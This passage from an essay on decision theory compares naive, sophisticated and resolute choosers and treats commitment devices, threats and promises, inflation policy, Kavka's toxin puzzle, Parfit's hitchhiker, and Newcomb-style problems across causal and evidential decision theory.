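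Machina's position is harder to accept when fairness isn't involved. Suppose a second player with the same tastes arrives at 12:03, and the operator offers her a choice between A and B. She takes the certain $2,400, while the first player, facing the same choice, keeps the 1/34 risk of getting nothing. The only difference between them is that the first player could have lost at noon. She also ran other risks before she met the operator, so she needs some way to decide how far back to count past risks.

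## Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

The player who leaves the switch at X keeps to a plan that she would reject if she met the operator for the first time at 12:03. People face a similar choice when a temptation comes between the plan and the act. Johanna Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, gives the example of someone who likes to stream a television show during her coffee break. She can watch nothing, watch one episode and go back to work, or watch two and leave her work unfinished. She knows how her preferences will shift:

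| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of the break | One episode | None | Two |
| After the first episode | Two | One | None |
| After the second episode | One | None | Two |

A naive chooser plans to watch one episode. When it ends, she follows her new preference and watches another. She ranked this outcome last when she made the plan, and she will rank it last again when the second episode is over.

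A sophisticated chooser reasons backward. She knows that after one episode she would choose a second, so her options are two episodes or none. At the start of the break she prefers none, so she has a boring coffee break and finishes her work. She has predicted her own behavior correctly and followed her preferences in the only choice she made, yet at every moment in the table she ranks watching one episode above watching none. The only thing preventing her from watching just one is that she would then choose a second.

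She could do better if she had a way to bind herself. Suppose she can pay a dollar for a timer that locks the screen after one episode. If a dollar matters less to her than an interesting break, she will buy the timer and watch one episode. This is still sophisticated choice, with one more option in the decision tree. Thoma points out that watching nothing is also a kind of precommitment, since the viewer gives up the first episode to keep herself from watching the second.

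A resolute chooser plans to watch one episode, watches it and stops, although at that moment she would rather continue. She needs no timer.

| Chooser | Result | Rank at the start | Rank after one episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Two episodes | 4th | 1st |
| Sophisticated, no timer | No episodes | 3rd | 4th |
| Sophisticated, with timer | One episode, minus $1 | 2nd | 3rd |
| Resolute | One episode | 1st | 2nd |

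### McClennen's case for resoluteness

The resolute viewer does better than either sophisticated viewer by both rankings, which is the core of McClennen's (1993) argument in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*. Binding oneself uses up resources, such as the viewer's dollar, and takes away freedom and flexibility. Ulysses can do nothing if his crew mutinies while he is tied to the mast, and the timer will lock the screen even if the viewer's boss gives her the afternoon off. Under McClennen's definition, a resolute agent must keep to her plan only if events unfold as she expected, so a resolute viewer given the afternoon off can watch the second episode.

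McClennen argues that these losses count against sophisticated choice because they are avoidable. The only obstacle to the better result is the agent's own habit of reconsidering at each step. He also points out that decision theorists recommend sophisticated over naive choice because sophisticated choosers do better, and assume that an agent who sees what she loses by being naive can learn to choose differently. If that argument is good, he says, it also supports moving from sophistication to resoluteness, and precommitment would then be advice for people who are not fully rational.

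McClennen defends resolve only when it works as cooperation between an agent's earlier and later selves, in which the plan leaves her better off from the standpoint of each moment than sophisticated choice would. He does not defend resolve that simply forces her later selves to serve her present wishes. He also accepts that the case for resolve is weaker for someone who doubts her own capacity to choose rationally.

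If every self should gain, the impatient agent's reason to resist the $60 oddly depends on whether she could have bought a commitment device that she never uses. Suppose she must choose on day 10 between $60 at once and $100 on day 12. If no device was available, a sophisticated chooser takes the $60. She prefers it on day 10, so waiting would be no improvement from that day's standpoint, and McClennen's argument gives her no reason to wait. If a device was on sale for $2 on day 0, a sophisticated chooser would have bought it and waited for the $100. Waiting without buying it would leave her $2 better off from the standpoint of both days, so McClennen's argument now gives her a reason to be resolute.

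Yudkowsky agrees with McClennen that resolute choice is better than sophisticated choice, and adds that needing no resolve is better still because it saves mental energy. His ideal agent uses a decision rule that gives the same answer no matter when she applies it. An exponential discounter dividing a stock over time is such an agent, and so is an expected-utility maximizer playing the game with the switch. Naive, sophisticated and resolute versions of either agent would act the same way.

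The viewer can't use this as advice during her coffee break, because she can't simply decide not to want the second episode. Yudkowsky uses it to compare decision rules, and considers it a flaw in a rule if its followers need resolve. McClennen's argument is meant to help people whose preferences do shift.

### A power or a reason

There are two ways to understand how a resolute chooser differs from others. She may have an unusual psychological power that makes her carry out her resolutions automatically. Or she may regard having adopted a plan as a reason to follow it.

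Suppose the viewer could cancel her resolution without effort or penalty as the first episode ends. If her resolve is only a power, she will cancel it, just as the impatient agent would pay on day 10 to escape her commitment. If she thinks the plan gives her a reason to follow it, she has been free to watch the second episode all along and chooses not to.

The first reading is consistent with the standard theory. It treats resolve as a free commitment device, and nobody denies that a free device is better than one that costs a dollar. McClennen needs the second reading because he claims that it is rational for the viewer to stop while she still prefers to go on. That claim requires rejecting separability, as Machina's agent does when she leaves the switch at X.

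In *Rational Self-Commitment*, Verbeek (2007) argues against the philosopher Scott Shapiro's version of the first reading, on which genuinely deciding to do something removes the alternatives. Verbeek's Ulysses is an office worker who decides to go home for dinner, but his route passes a bar called the Sirens, where his friends are drinking. If deciding made it impossible for him to enter the bar, people could cure weakness of will just by making decisions. Nor could anyone criticize Ulysses for breaking his decision, since going in would show that he had never really decided. Verbeek wants to explain why Ulysses *should* not enter the bar, even though he can.

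### Bratman on plans

The philosopher Michael Bratman offers such an account. People have little time to deliberate and often lack information when they need it, so they settle some questions in advance. As Verbeek explains the theory, someone who plans to attend a conference can choose her sessions later, but she must now work out how to get there. She also stops considering a faculty meeting on the same day. She could still go to the meeting, but it would be irrational to reopen the question unless she learned something new, because plans would be of little use if people reconsidered them every time they had to act.

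According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman's theory includes a general rational pressure to keep to a plan as long as there is no problem with it. John Broome's example of Abraham shows why this could matter. God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac on a mountain. Suppose that obeying God and saving Isaac are such different values that neither option is better, yet they are not equally good. Abraham may then reasonably set out, and at the foot of the mountain he may just as reasonably turn back. But turning back is worse than never having set out, because he has already damaged his son's trust. Keeping to a plan would protect him from this result without requiring him to act against a preference.

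The viewer does have to act against a preference, and Bratman adds a *no-regret condition* for cases like hers. A planner should take seriously how she will see things when the plan is finished. The viewer knows that after a second episode she will wish she had stopped at one, so she should keep to her plan. Bratman does not make this an absolute rule, because regret can be misguided. The condition also separates his view from McClennen's in Kavka's toxin puzzle. McClennen thinks it is rational to drink the toxin, but the no-regret condition gives no reason to, because someone who doesn't drink it will have nothing to regret.

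However, it is unclear how much the plan contributes to this argument. Verbeek observes that the prospect of regret is already a consideration when Ulysses reaches the bar. A viewer who had made no plan would also regret the second episode, and so would have the same reason to stop.

### When the point of a plan has gone

The main objection to treating plans as reasons is that a plan gives no reason to act once it has served its purpose. The viewer resolved to stop after one episode so that she could safely start it. By the time she has to stop, she has already enjoyed that episode, and watching another would not change that. Stopping would still let her finish her work, but by then she cares less about her work than about the second episode. Thoma describes this as a worry about being moved by the "dead hand of the past".

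The philosopher David Gauthier replies that we should evaluate ways of deliberating instead of single acts. He proposes that an agent ask whether keeping her resolution will leave her worse off than if she had never made one. Without a resolution, the viewer would have watched nothing. Even after the first episode she prefers one episode to none, so by this test she should stop.

Thoma answers that this way of deliberating is best only according to the viewer's earlier preferences. After the first episode, the viewer would prefer a way of deliberating that let her watch two. Gauthier also suggests that she consult her preferences about similar choices in the future, since even now she wants to watch only one episode tomorrow. But she would prefer a rule that allowed an exception just this once.

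Thoma also rejects McClennen's picture of cooperation between selves. If the selves are separate agents, the later one never agreed to the resolution. The later self is like a farmer who returns from a break to find that a neighbor has finished harvesting her field unasked and now expects help in return. If the selves are one agent, she has changed her mind, and it is hard to see why she should act on a preference she no longer has. McClennen could correctly reply that his resolute viewer gets a better result than the sophisticated one by both sets of preferences. But this shows only that she is better off being the kind of person who will stop, not that she has a reason to stop once she has had the benefit.

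A more modest reply is that the viewer has grounds to distrust her later preference. Verbeek's Ulysses decides early because he suspects he will misjudge the value of an evening at the bar when his friends are calling to him. Verbeek contrasts him with Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls disgusting but has noticed that older boys do not. Mark can also foresee that his preferences will change, but he has no reason to think his later judgment will be worse, so he shouldn't resolve to avoid girls for life.

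Thoma reaches a similar position. She thinks the arguments for resisting temptation fail if an agent's preferences at the time set the standard for rational action. But those preferences may misrepresent what the agent cares about. If the viewer cares most about finishing her work the whole time, and is only briefly confused about this, she should stop watching for that reason and needs no special theory of resolve. The earlier preference isn't always the more accurate one. Thoma cites a woman who plans to give birth without an epidural and asks for one during labor, when she may understand better what she wants.

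In the television case, the most convincing reason to follow the plan is distrust of the viewer's later preference, since she prefers a second episode only until she has watched it. But this supports less than McClennen claims, because the plan then has authority only as a record of better judgment, and would lose it if her later judgment were equally good. Bratman himself accepts in *Rational Planning Agency* that the general usefulness of planning does not fully explain why someone should follow a plan in a particular case.

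An agent may not need a plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alternative from Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman, who imagine someone taking a break from an important memo to surf the web. One more second of surfing never determines whether she finishes the memo, but she has to stop in time to finish it. On their view, there are many moments when she may stop, even though surfing a little longer would be better at each of them. It doesn't matter whether she chose the moment beforehand.

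### Which type are people?

Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, tried to find out how people actually choose, using gambles instead of temptations. They gave 50 students at the University of York twelve decision trees, in three sets with different prizes and probabilities. One tree began with a choice between two branches:

- The first branch gave a 25% chance of £31, and otherwise £1.
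- The second gave a 25% chance of reaching another choice, between £30 for certain and an 80% chance of £50, and otherwise nothing.

Consider a student with preferences like those in the Allais paradox. Offered £30 for certain or an 80% chance of £50, she takes the £30. Now suppose she must first choose between two branches of a decision tree. The first branch pays £31 with a 25% chance and £1 otherwise. The second gives her a 25% chance of getting the original choice, and nothing otherwise. Taking the second branch and gambling amounts to a 20% chance of £50, which she prefers to the first branch. If she is naive, she takes the second branch intending to gamble, but accepts the £30 if she gets the choice. The first branch would have paid her £1 more whether or not she was lucky. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she would accept the £30, so she takes the first branch. If she is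 resolute, she takes the second branch and gambles if she gets the choice.

The students also bid for the right to play each tree. In each group of five, the highest bidder on one randomly chosen tree paid the second-highest bid and received what she had won on that tree. Sophisticated choosers should bid less for a tree if they expect to abandon its best plan, so the bids help to identify them. The researchers fitted a model of each type to all 24 of a student's responses, allowing for errors and the student's attitude to risk, and picked the type that fitted best.

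By this measure, 25 students were naive, 20 resolute and 5 sophisticated. The distinction matters only for people who do not maximize expected utility. Among the 28 students who clearly did not, 15 were naive, 12 resolute and one sophisticated. This result fits poorly with economists' usual assumption that people with inconsistent preferences are sophisticated.

The split between naive and resolute students is less secure. In the researchers' model, the two types make the same bids and differ only in their choices on six of the twelve trees. Hey and Lotito note that people in such experiments give a different answer 25–35% of the time when asked the same question twice. Some classifications were also close; one student had a 63% probability of being naive and a 31% probability of being sophisticated. The researchers had not expected so many resolute students, and suggested that 15 minutes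 of compulsory bidding and practice on each set had given them time to settle on a strategy. The results also can't show whether the resolute students felt any pull to change course, or whether they thought having a plan gave them a reason to stick to it.

A second experiment found even more resolute people and far fewer naive ones. Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, had 71 people in Rome divide €40 between two risky options, then divide whatever they had put on the winning option between two more. They did this 27 times with different probabilities. The best-fitting type was resolute for 39 people, sophisticated for 16, and either naive or "myopic" (treating the first division as if it were the last) for the other 16. But for about half of the participants, no type fitted significantly better than all the others. Of the 36 people the researchers could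 classify more confidently, 61% were resolute and 17% sophisticated.

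## Commitments that work by being foreseen

The television viewer buys a timer to control her own later behavior. People can also bind themselves to change what someone else does, even if they don't expect their own preferences to change. Yudkowsky takes his example from McClennen, who described a game between two players called Row and Column. Row moves first and plays either No-D or D. Column then plays either No-U or U. Each cell of the table gives Row's payoff, then Column's.

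| | Column plays No-U | Column plays U |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays No-D | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row plays D | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column does better with U whatever Row does. It gives her 4 instead of 3 if he has played No-D, and 2 instead of 1 if he has played D. Row can work this out, so he expects to get 1 from No-D and 2 from D, and he plays D. Column replies with U and they get 2 each, although both would have preferred the top left cell, where he gets 4 and she gets 3.

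In this game only Column has a move that is best whatever the other player does, whereas in the better-known prisoner's dilemma both players have one. If Row could count on Column to play No-U, he would play No-D, because 4 is more than 3. McClennen therefore holds Column responsible for the bad result, since she loses the 3 because Row knows that she would take the 4.

Suppose that before Row moves, Column can pay 0.2 for a device that prevents her from playing U. Row then plays No-D, and Column gets 3 − 0.2 = 2.8. This is 0.8 more than she would get without the device, which would be worth buying at any price below 1.

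But the device helps only if Row knows about it. If Column installs it secretly, Row still expects U and plays D. The device then forces Column to play No-U, which gives her 1, her worst payoff even before the cost of the device.

Yudkowsky points out that Column would be wiser to commit to playing No-U only if Row plays No-D. If Row hasn't heard about this commitment and plays D, Column can still play U and get 2. The conditional commitment also works on a more skeptical opponent. Suppose Row thinks Column has bound herself with probability p. No-D is worth 4p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 3p to him. If her commitment is unconditional, D is worth 3p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 + p, so he plays No-D only if p is above 1/2. If it is conditional, D is worth 2 whether or not she has bound herself, so he plays No-D as long as p is above 1/3.

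Column's preferences never reverse. She prefers 4 to 3 when she buys the device, and she still does after Row has played No-D. Ulysses binds himself because the song will change what he wants. Column has to convince Row that she is committed, but nobody else's behavior depended on what Ulysses resolved, so he could have kept a resolution secret if it was sure to hold.

### Threats and promises

Column's device lets her make a promise that Row can believe. Schelling studied such commitments in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up some of her freedom of choice, provided the other side can see that she has done so.

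Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) compares promises and threats through two stories about farmers. In the first, which he adapts from David Hume, a farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbor's a week later. Both would do better harvesting together than alone. But the farmer will retire to Florida after the harvest, so he needn't worry about his reputation, and he doesn't care about his neighbor. Once his own crops are in, helping with hers would take effort and gain him nothing. She foresees that he won't return the favor, so she doesn't help him. He is in the same position as Column.

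In the second story, the two farmers share the upkeep of a lane. The neighbor considers stopping, because she expects the farmer to maintain the lane alone if he has to. He threatens to let it fall into disrepair if she does. If she believes him, she will keep doing her share. But if she stops anyway, carrying out the threat will leave him worse off than doing all the work himself.

If the farmer's promise succeeds, he has to spend days in his neighbor's fields. If his threat succeeds, he has nothing further to do, because a threat burdens the person who makes it only when it fails and has to be carried out.

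### A government with steady aims

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can face Column's problem with its own citizens. A government that has a fixed idea of what is good for society and understands how its policies work can still do badly by choosing the best policy at each moment, because what people do now depends on what they expect it to do later.

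Kydland and Prescott's "Rules Rather than Discretion" (1977) gives the example of a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. But once houses are there, the best policy is to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this and build, and the government then has to pay for the levees. If the government could bind itself not to protect the houses, people wouldn't build there. Like a successful threat, this commitment would never have to be carried out, because there would be no houses to leave unprotected.

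Patents work more like promises. Once someone has invented a product, the public would benefit if anyone could copy it. But inventors who expected the government to allow copying would have less reason to invent.

Kydland and Prescott's main example is inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only if inflation is higher than people expected when they set prices and wages. In symbols, u = u* + λ(e − x), where u is unemployment, u* its natural rate, e expected inflation, x actual inflation and λ a positive constant.

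Suppose, for illustration, that the natural rate is 5%, that λ is 1, and that the harm to society is four times the unemployment rate plus the square of the inflation rate. The government chooses x after people have formed their expectations, so it minimizes 4 × (5 + e − x) + x². It therefore chooses x = 2, whatever people expected. The table shows the harm in each case.

| | Inflation is 0% | Inflation is 2% |
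|---|---|---|
| People expected 0% | 20 | 16 |
| People expected 2% | 28 | 24 |

The government does better by choosing 2% whatever people expect. People understand this and expect 2%, so the harm is 24 and the inflation doesn't lower unemployment, which stays at 5%. A binding rule of zero inflation would reduce the harm to 20 if people believed it. If they didn't believe it, the harm would be 28, the worst result in the table, just as Column gets her worst payoff from a commitment that Row doesn't know about.

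Kydland and Prescott stress that this government considers the effect of each decision on the entire future, so it isn't shortsighted. But by the time it chooses, people have already acted on what they expected it to do, so it has no reason to consider how those expectations affected them. Choosing step by step gives the best overall result only if expected policy doesn't affect what people do now, or if what they do now doesn't affect the social objective. Kydland and Prescott call the step-by-step policy "consistent" and the better plan "inconsistent", because the government would abandon the better plan if it could.

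Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, where citizens have no conflict of interest.

According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), this argument changed how economists understood the high inflation of the 1970s, which might have come from governments' inability to commit rather than from irrational policy. The Academy also traces the central bank reforms that many countries undertook from the early 1990s to this research, but says only that the reforms were arguably an important factor in the low inflation that followed.

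### Parfit's hitchhiker

Someone who can read another person's intentions doesn't need to see a commitment device. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a traveler is dying in the desert when a driver offers to take her to the city in exchange for $1,000, which the traveler would have to withdraw from a cash machine when they arrive. The driver can't enforce the deal, but detects lies with 99% accuracy and won't help someone she thinks is lying. Being left in the desert would be as bad for the traveler as losing $1,000,000.

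If the traveler knows whether she would pay, her expected losses are:

- If she would pay: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990
- If she would not pay: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Payers do better even when the driver is much less perceptive. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, considers a driver who is right 70% of the time. Payers then lose $300,700 on average, and non-payers lose $700,000. With these stakes, payers do better whenever the driver's accuracy is above about 50.03%.

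Once the traveler is safely in the city, paying no longer benefits her, so a causal agent refuses. An evidential agent also refuses, although she would take one box in Newcomb's problem. She already knows that the driver has rescued her, so learning that she had paid would tell her only that she was $1,000 poorer. If either agent foresees this in the desert, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her there. Both would accept a binding commitment to pay, even if it cost up to $979,010 extra.

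Topper compares the driver's judgment to a reputation. People who break promises usually lose others' trust in later dealings, but the traveler loses the driver's trust before she has broken any promise, because the driver can tell what she plans to do.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the traveler should pay, and argue that the case is equivalent to a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Many people share their intuition, but Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that it may be partly moral, since a traveler who refuses betrays someone who saved her life. Kavka's toxin puzzle avoids this complication, because the billionaire tells you that you don't need to drink the toxin to be paid.

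### Why a rational agent cannot intend to drink

In *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983), a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that would make you ill for a day. A brain scanner will check whether you have the intention. Your son, a Pentagon strategist, suggests that you hire a hitman to kill you, or sign an agreement to give everything you own to your least favorite political party, if you don't drink. But the contract bans outside incentives, which rules out both. As midnight approaches, you grit your teeth and mutter that you will drink the toxin.

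The argument that this cannot succeed has four steps:

1. By the afternoon drinking can't affect the money, so you will have a good reason not to drink and no reason to drink.
2. If you are rational, you therefore won't drink.
3. If you know at midnight that you are rational and that step 1 is true, you will expect not to drink.
4. You cannot intend to do something that you are confident you won't do.

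Kavka's own explanation is that an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for acting. If it were a command you gave yourself, you could watch the clock and give the command at midnight. But the million dollars is a reason to *have* the intention, not a reason to drink.

He compares intentions to beliefs. If someone offered you a million dollars to believe that the moon was hollow, you would have an excellent reason to want the belief but no evidence for it. Similarly, wanting an intention isn't enough to produce one.

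*So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?* distinguishes rational constraints on intention from metaphysical ones. If a constraint is only rational, someone might still acquire the intention by a non-rational route, such as hypnosis. The four-step argument establishes only a rational constraint, because it assumes that you are rational and know it. Someone who mistakenly thought she would have a reason to drink in the afternoon, or who expected to act irrationally, could intend to drink.

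### The case for drinking

Gauthier and McClennen reject step 1. They hold that someone who forms the intention will have a good enough reason to drink when the time comes.

Gauthier begins with a precommitment that Kavka's contract would forbid. Suppose you could spend the night strapped to a couch with a tube in your mouth and a timer set to release the toxin in the morning. If this satisfied the donor, you would probably accept a miserable night and a day's illness for a million dollars. Gauthier argues that it must then be rational simply to decide to drink, since this earns the same money and spares you the night on the couch.

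An opponent can agree that it would be rational to make up your mind to drink, if you could, but deny that it would be rational to drink. Gauthier's reply depends on his view of what makes deliberation rational. A farmer who judges each act only by its effects from that moment on cannot sincerely assure his neighbor that he will return her help, so he harvests alone. If he were willing to honor his assurance, he would get her help and be better off, even after helping her in return. Gauthier concludes that a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes the agent's life go as well as possible, counting both the opportunities it opens and the acts it leads to. On his view, an act is rational if it results from deliberating in this way.

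The agent applies the test Gauthier proposed for the television viewer, comparing the result of keeping her commitment with the result of never having made one. In the toxin case, she would rather be ill for a day and have the million than be healthy without it, so she drinks.

This test doesn't require people to keep every commitment. Suppose a woman promises to meet a friend tomorrow, forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for an important interview. She would have done better to promise nothing, so she may break the promise if the friend will hardly mind. But suppose she offers $100 for something the owner would have sold for $50. If it is worth more than $100 to her, she should pay the full amount, because the deal still leaves her better off than making no offer. If she were willing to break any agreement in which she had offered too much, people who knew this would not deal with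 her.

McClennen also holds that drinking is rational, as a case of resolute choice. The plan seems to meet his condition that it benefit the agent at every stage, because even in the afternoon the drinker prefers her situation to that of a sophisticated chooser, who never got the million. In *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, Mele (1996) criticizes both answers, which rely on a connection between rationally forming an intention and rationally acting on it.

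### Failed threats and unlucky promises

Gauthier's test treats threats differently from promises. If the neighbor stops maintaining the lane despite the farmer's threat, letting the lane deteriorate will leave the farmer worse off than if he had never threatened her, so he shouldn't carry out the threat. If he knows this beforehand, he can't make the threat sincerely. Gauthier had previously defended nuclear deterrence as rational, and he acknowledges that this result undermines his defense.

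Some promises fail the test for the same reason. Suppose the farmer values harvesting alone at 5. If he and his neighbor help each other, the result has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to him and a 20% chance of being worth 0. Exchanging help is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 to him on average, so he would like to promise his help. But if he is unlucky, keeping the promise will leave him worse off than if he had made none, so under the test he should break it.

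His neighbor can foresee this. She values harvesting alone at 9, helping and being helped in return at 10, and helping without return at 0. If he will help her only when he is lucky, helping him has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8 to her, which is less than 9, so she refuses. Both would have expected to gain from a promise that he would keep whether or not he was lucky.

Gauthier partly solves this by applying the test to general policies. A company may do well overall by retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices, even if one act of retaliation is costly. Its managers can then ask whether they are better off retaliating now than if they had never adopted the policy. But no policy could make it rational to carry out what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, one that would bring disaster on the person who made it. He accepts that a rational agent therefore can't sincerely make such a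 threat, even when making it would give her the best prospects.

### Making oneself irrational

Parfit gives a different explanation of why someone might want to be the kind of person who drinks the toxin. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he describes an armed robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, then says he loves his children and asks the robber to kill them. Threats no longer influence him, so the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Parfit named the case after Schelling, who had discussed how irrationality can be an advantage in such situations.

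It was rational for the man to take the drug, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. Parfit calls this *rational irrationality*. If the billionaire's contract allowed hypnosis, by the same reasoning it would be rational to hire a hypnotist to convince you that drinking the toxin was rational. You would get the million, but drinking the toxin would still be irrational.

Gauthier discusses an objector who takes this position, and says that the objector might be Parfit. The objector argues that a false belief can improve someone's life, and she may have good reason to acquire it, but this doesn't make it true. Likewise, it may be useful to believe that drinking is rational even though it isn't. Gauthier replies that actions have no equivalent of truth, so we can judge whether an act is rational only by the deliberation that led to it.

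He admits that the objector's position is consistent, but he complains that it requires a rational agent to work around her own rationality. This is unnecessary if another account of rationality lets her succeed without doing so.

Both sides accept the advantages of being a drinker, so those advantages can't settle the dispute. The case against drinking is strongest in the afternoon, when the agent already has the million. The television viewer had some reason to distrust her preference for a second episode, since it would soon pass. The toxin drinker has no such reason, because her preferences haven't changed since midnight. Gauthier asks her to compare drinking with never having formed the intention, but she can no longer choose that. She keeps the million either way and can choose only whether to be ill.

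Gauthier's treatment of threats also weakens his case. If an apocalyptic threat is very likely to succeed, being willing to carry it out could improve the agent's prospects. Gauthier still thinks she should not carry it out if it fails, because she then knows that making it has turned out badly. A critic can ask why the drinker shouldn't also consider what she knows, which is that the money is already hers. Gauthier would answer that her plan has gone as she hoped. This is a good reason to be glad she formed the intention, but it doesn't identify anything she would gain by drinking.

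Someone who rejects drinking for these reasons could still think that the traveler should pay the driver. The billionaire pays for the intention to drink, whether or not you later drink. In Kavka's story, you think of Newcomb's problem and hope to find that the previous winners were the people who went on to drink, but a private investigator discovers that nobody has received the offer before. In an alternative version, he finds that past winners drank less often than past losers, so drinking is no sign of having won the money. But if the driver can tell with 99% accuracy who will pay, whether a traveler would pay strongly predicts whether she gets out of the desert.

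## Does Newcomb's problem show causal decision theory to be dynamically inconsistent?

Like the driver in the desert, Newcomb's predictor responds to what an agent will do later, so a causal agent has a strong reason to commit to taking one box before the predictor studies her. When the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxers can expect $979,000 more than two-boxers, so she would pay up to that amount for the commitment. Once the boxes are in place, she would pay up to $1,000 to get out of it.

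In the chapter on precommitment, Yudkowsky asks whether she would also bind herself in the chewing-gum problem.

### Boxes and gum

The gum problem is a version of *Solomon's problem*, named after a story by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. In their story, kings who lack charisma tend to act unjustly and to lose their thrones in revolts, although the injustice doesn't cause the revolts. Solomon wants to send for another man's wife. Doing so would be a sign that he lacks charisma, and he wonders whether that is a reason to refrain.

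Yudkowsky's version gives these rates of death from throat abscesses:

| | Has the gene | Lacks the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Chews gum | 89% | 8% |
| Doesn't chew gum | 99% | 11% |

Suppose 90% of chewers have the gene and only 10% of other people do. Then 80.9% of chewers die of abscesses, compared with 19.8% of non-chewers. These totals make gum look deadly, even though it protects everyone who chews it.

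A causal agent chews the gum. If she thinks she has a 50% chance of carrying the gene, her risk of death is 48.5% with gum and 55% without it. These figures are the same whether she decides a year ahead or just before chewing, because neither decision can change her genes, so she would refuse even a free commitment to avoid gum.

Gibbard and Harper held that Newcomb's problem has the same structure as Solomon's. Nozick, who favored taking both boxes, challenged one-boxers to say what difference between the problems could justify following dominance in one but not the other. Yudkowsky answers that an agent who follows causal decision theory would pay a large sum to commit to taking one box, but would pay nothing to commit to avoiding gum in his version of Solomon's problem. This is because her resolution affects what the predictor does but not which genes she has.

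Causal theorists can't easily deny this difference, because it follows from their own rule, but they can deny that it matters once the boxes are in place. By then her choice can't change what is in the closed box, just as chewing gum can't change her genes.

### The charge and the causal theorist's reply

Yudkowsky concludes that the causal agent is dynamically inconsistent. She judges in advance that taking one box is the best plan, but she can foresee that she will judge it wrong when she has to choose.

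Wolfgang Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* offers a more exact test. A plan is *choosable* if an agent could rationally settle on it in advance, when she is sure that she would follow it. It is *implementable* if, at each choice point, she could rationally do what it says. Schwarz calls an agent dynamically consistent if the same plans are choosable and implementable. For an agent who follows causal decision theory and starts planning before the prediction, taking one box is choosable but not implementable, while chewing in the gum problem is both choosable and implementable.

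The causal theorist can reply that the agent hasn't reversed any of her preferences. She wants as much money as possible throughout, just as Column does in McClennen's game. Deciding early can put a million dollars in the box, while deciding late can only determine whether she also gets the $1,000. Similarly, a student who studies the night before an exam but not the night after hasn't changed her mind about the value of studying.

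Yudkowsky's answer depends on *time-invariance*. A problem is time-invariant if a fixed act at a fixed time brings the same outcome no matter when the agent decided on it. The student's case doesn't fit this definition, because studying after the exam is a different act at a different time. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent will pick up one box or two at noon, and might decide either before the prediction or at the last moment. If the predictor foresees early and late decisions equally well, people who pick up one box usually get the million in either case. Yet the causal rule's recommendation changes with the time of the decision.

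An agent can have good reason to change her answer when a problem isn't time-invariant. If the predictor could detect only resolutions made by breakfast, she would gain nothing by deciding at noon to take one box. She could sensibly commit to one box at breakfast if she had the chance, and take both boxes at noon if she hadn't committed.

### Newcomb's Soda

Yudkowsky argues that the evidential rule has the opposite fault. The gum problem doesn't test this well, because people have the gene from birth, so an early resolution to avoid gum might be as much a sign of lacking the gene as avoiding gum later. Yudkowsky therefore devised *Newcomb's Soda*, in which the agent can decide before the hidden cause exists.

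An experimenter gives a subject one of two sodas, chosen at random with equal chances, without telling her which. The chocolate soda produces an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the vanilla soda produces an unconscious desire for vanilla. She then chooses one of the two ice creams to eat. Everyone who drinks the chocolate soda receives $1,000,000 after the study, whatever they eat. Everyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. Among earlier subjects, 90% of those who ate chocolate ice cream had drunk the chocolate soda, and 90% of those who ate vanilla had drunk the vanilla soda.

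With the ice cream in front of her, an evidential agent treats her choice as news about which soda she drank:

- Chocolate: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000
- Vanilla: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000

She eats the chocolate. But if she could commit herself before the experimenter assigned the sodas, her commitment would tell her nothing about which one she was going to get:

- Chocolate: 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000
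- Vanilla: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $501,000

She would pay up to $1,000 beforehand to commit herself to vanilla, and up to $799,000 afterward to get out of that commitment. A causal agent chooses vanilla at both times, because choosing it earns $1,000 more and can't affect which soda the agent gets.

An evidential theorist could defend the switch by saying that the agent's preferences haven't changed, only the evidence her choice would give her. The philosopher Arif Ahmed argues this way about a related case, in a passage that Neal (2026) quotes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. In that case, a player in Newcomb's game can take a genetic test that reveals what the predictor put in the box. Before the test, her choice is a symptom of what the box contains, and afterward it isn't. Ahmed concludes that she faces two different problems and may rationally act differently in them.

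Yudkowsky sees no relevant difference between this defense and the causal theorist's. Each agent defends her switch by citing a change in the relation that her own theory treats as important. If the evidential agent can't excuse her switch by saying that her choice has become evidence, the causal agent can't excuse hers by saying that her choice has lost its effect.

I. e., whether a problem counts as time-invariant depends on what it means for an act to "bring" an outcome:

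| | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's Soda |
|---|---|---|
| What the decision causes | Deciding early on one box fills it; deciding late does not | Choosing vanilla adds $1,000, early or late |
| What people who perform the act receive on average | One-boxers get about $990,000, early or late | Vanilla eaters get $501,000 if they decided early and $101,000 if late |

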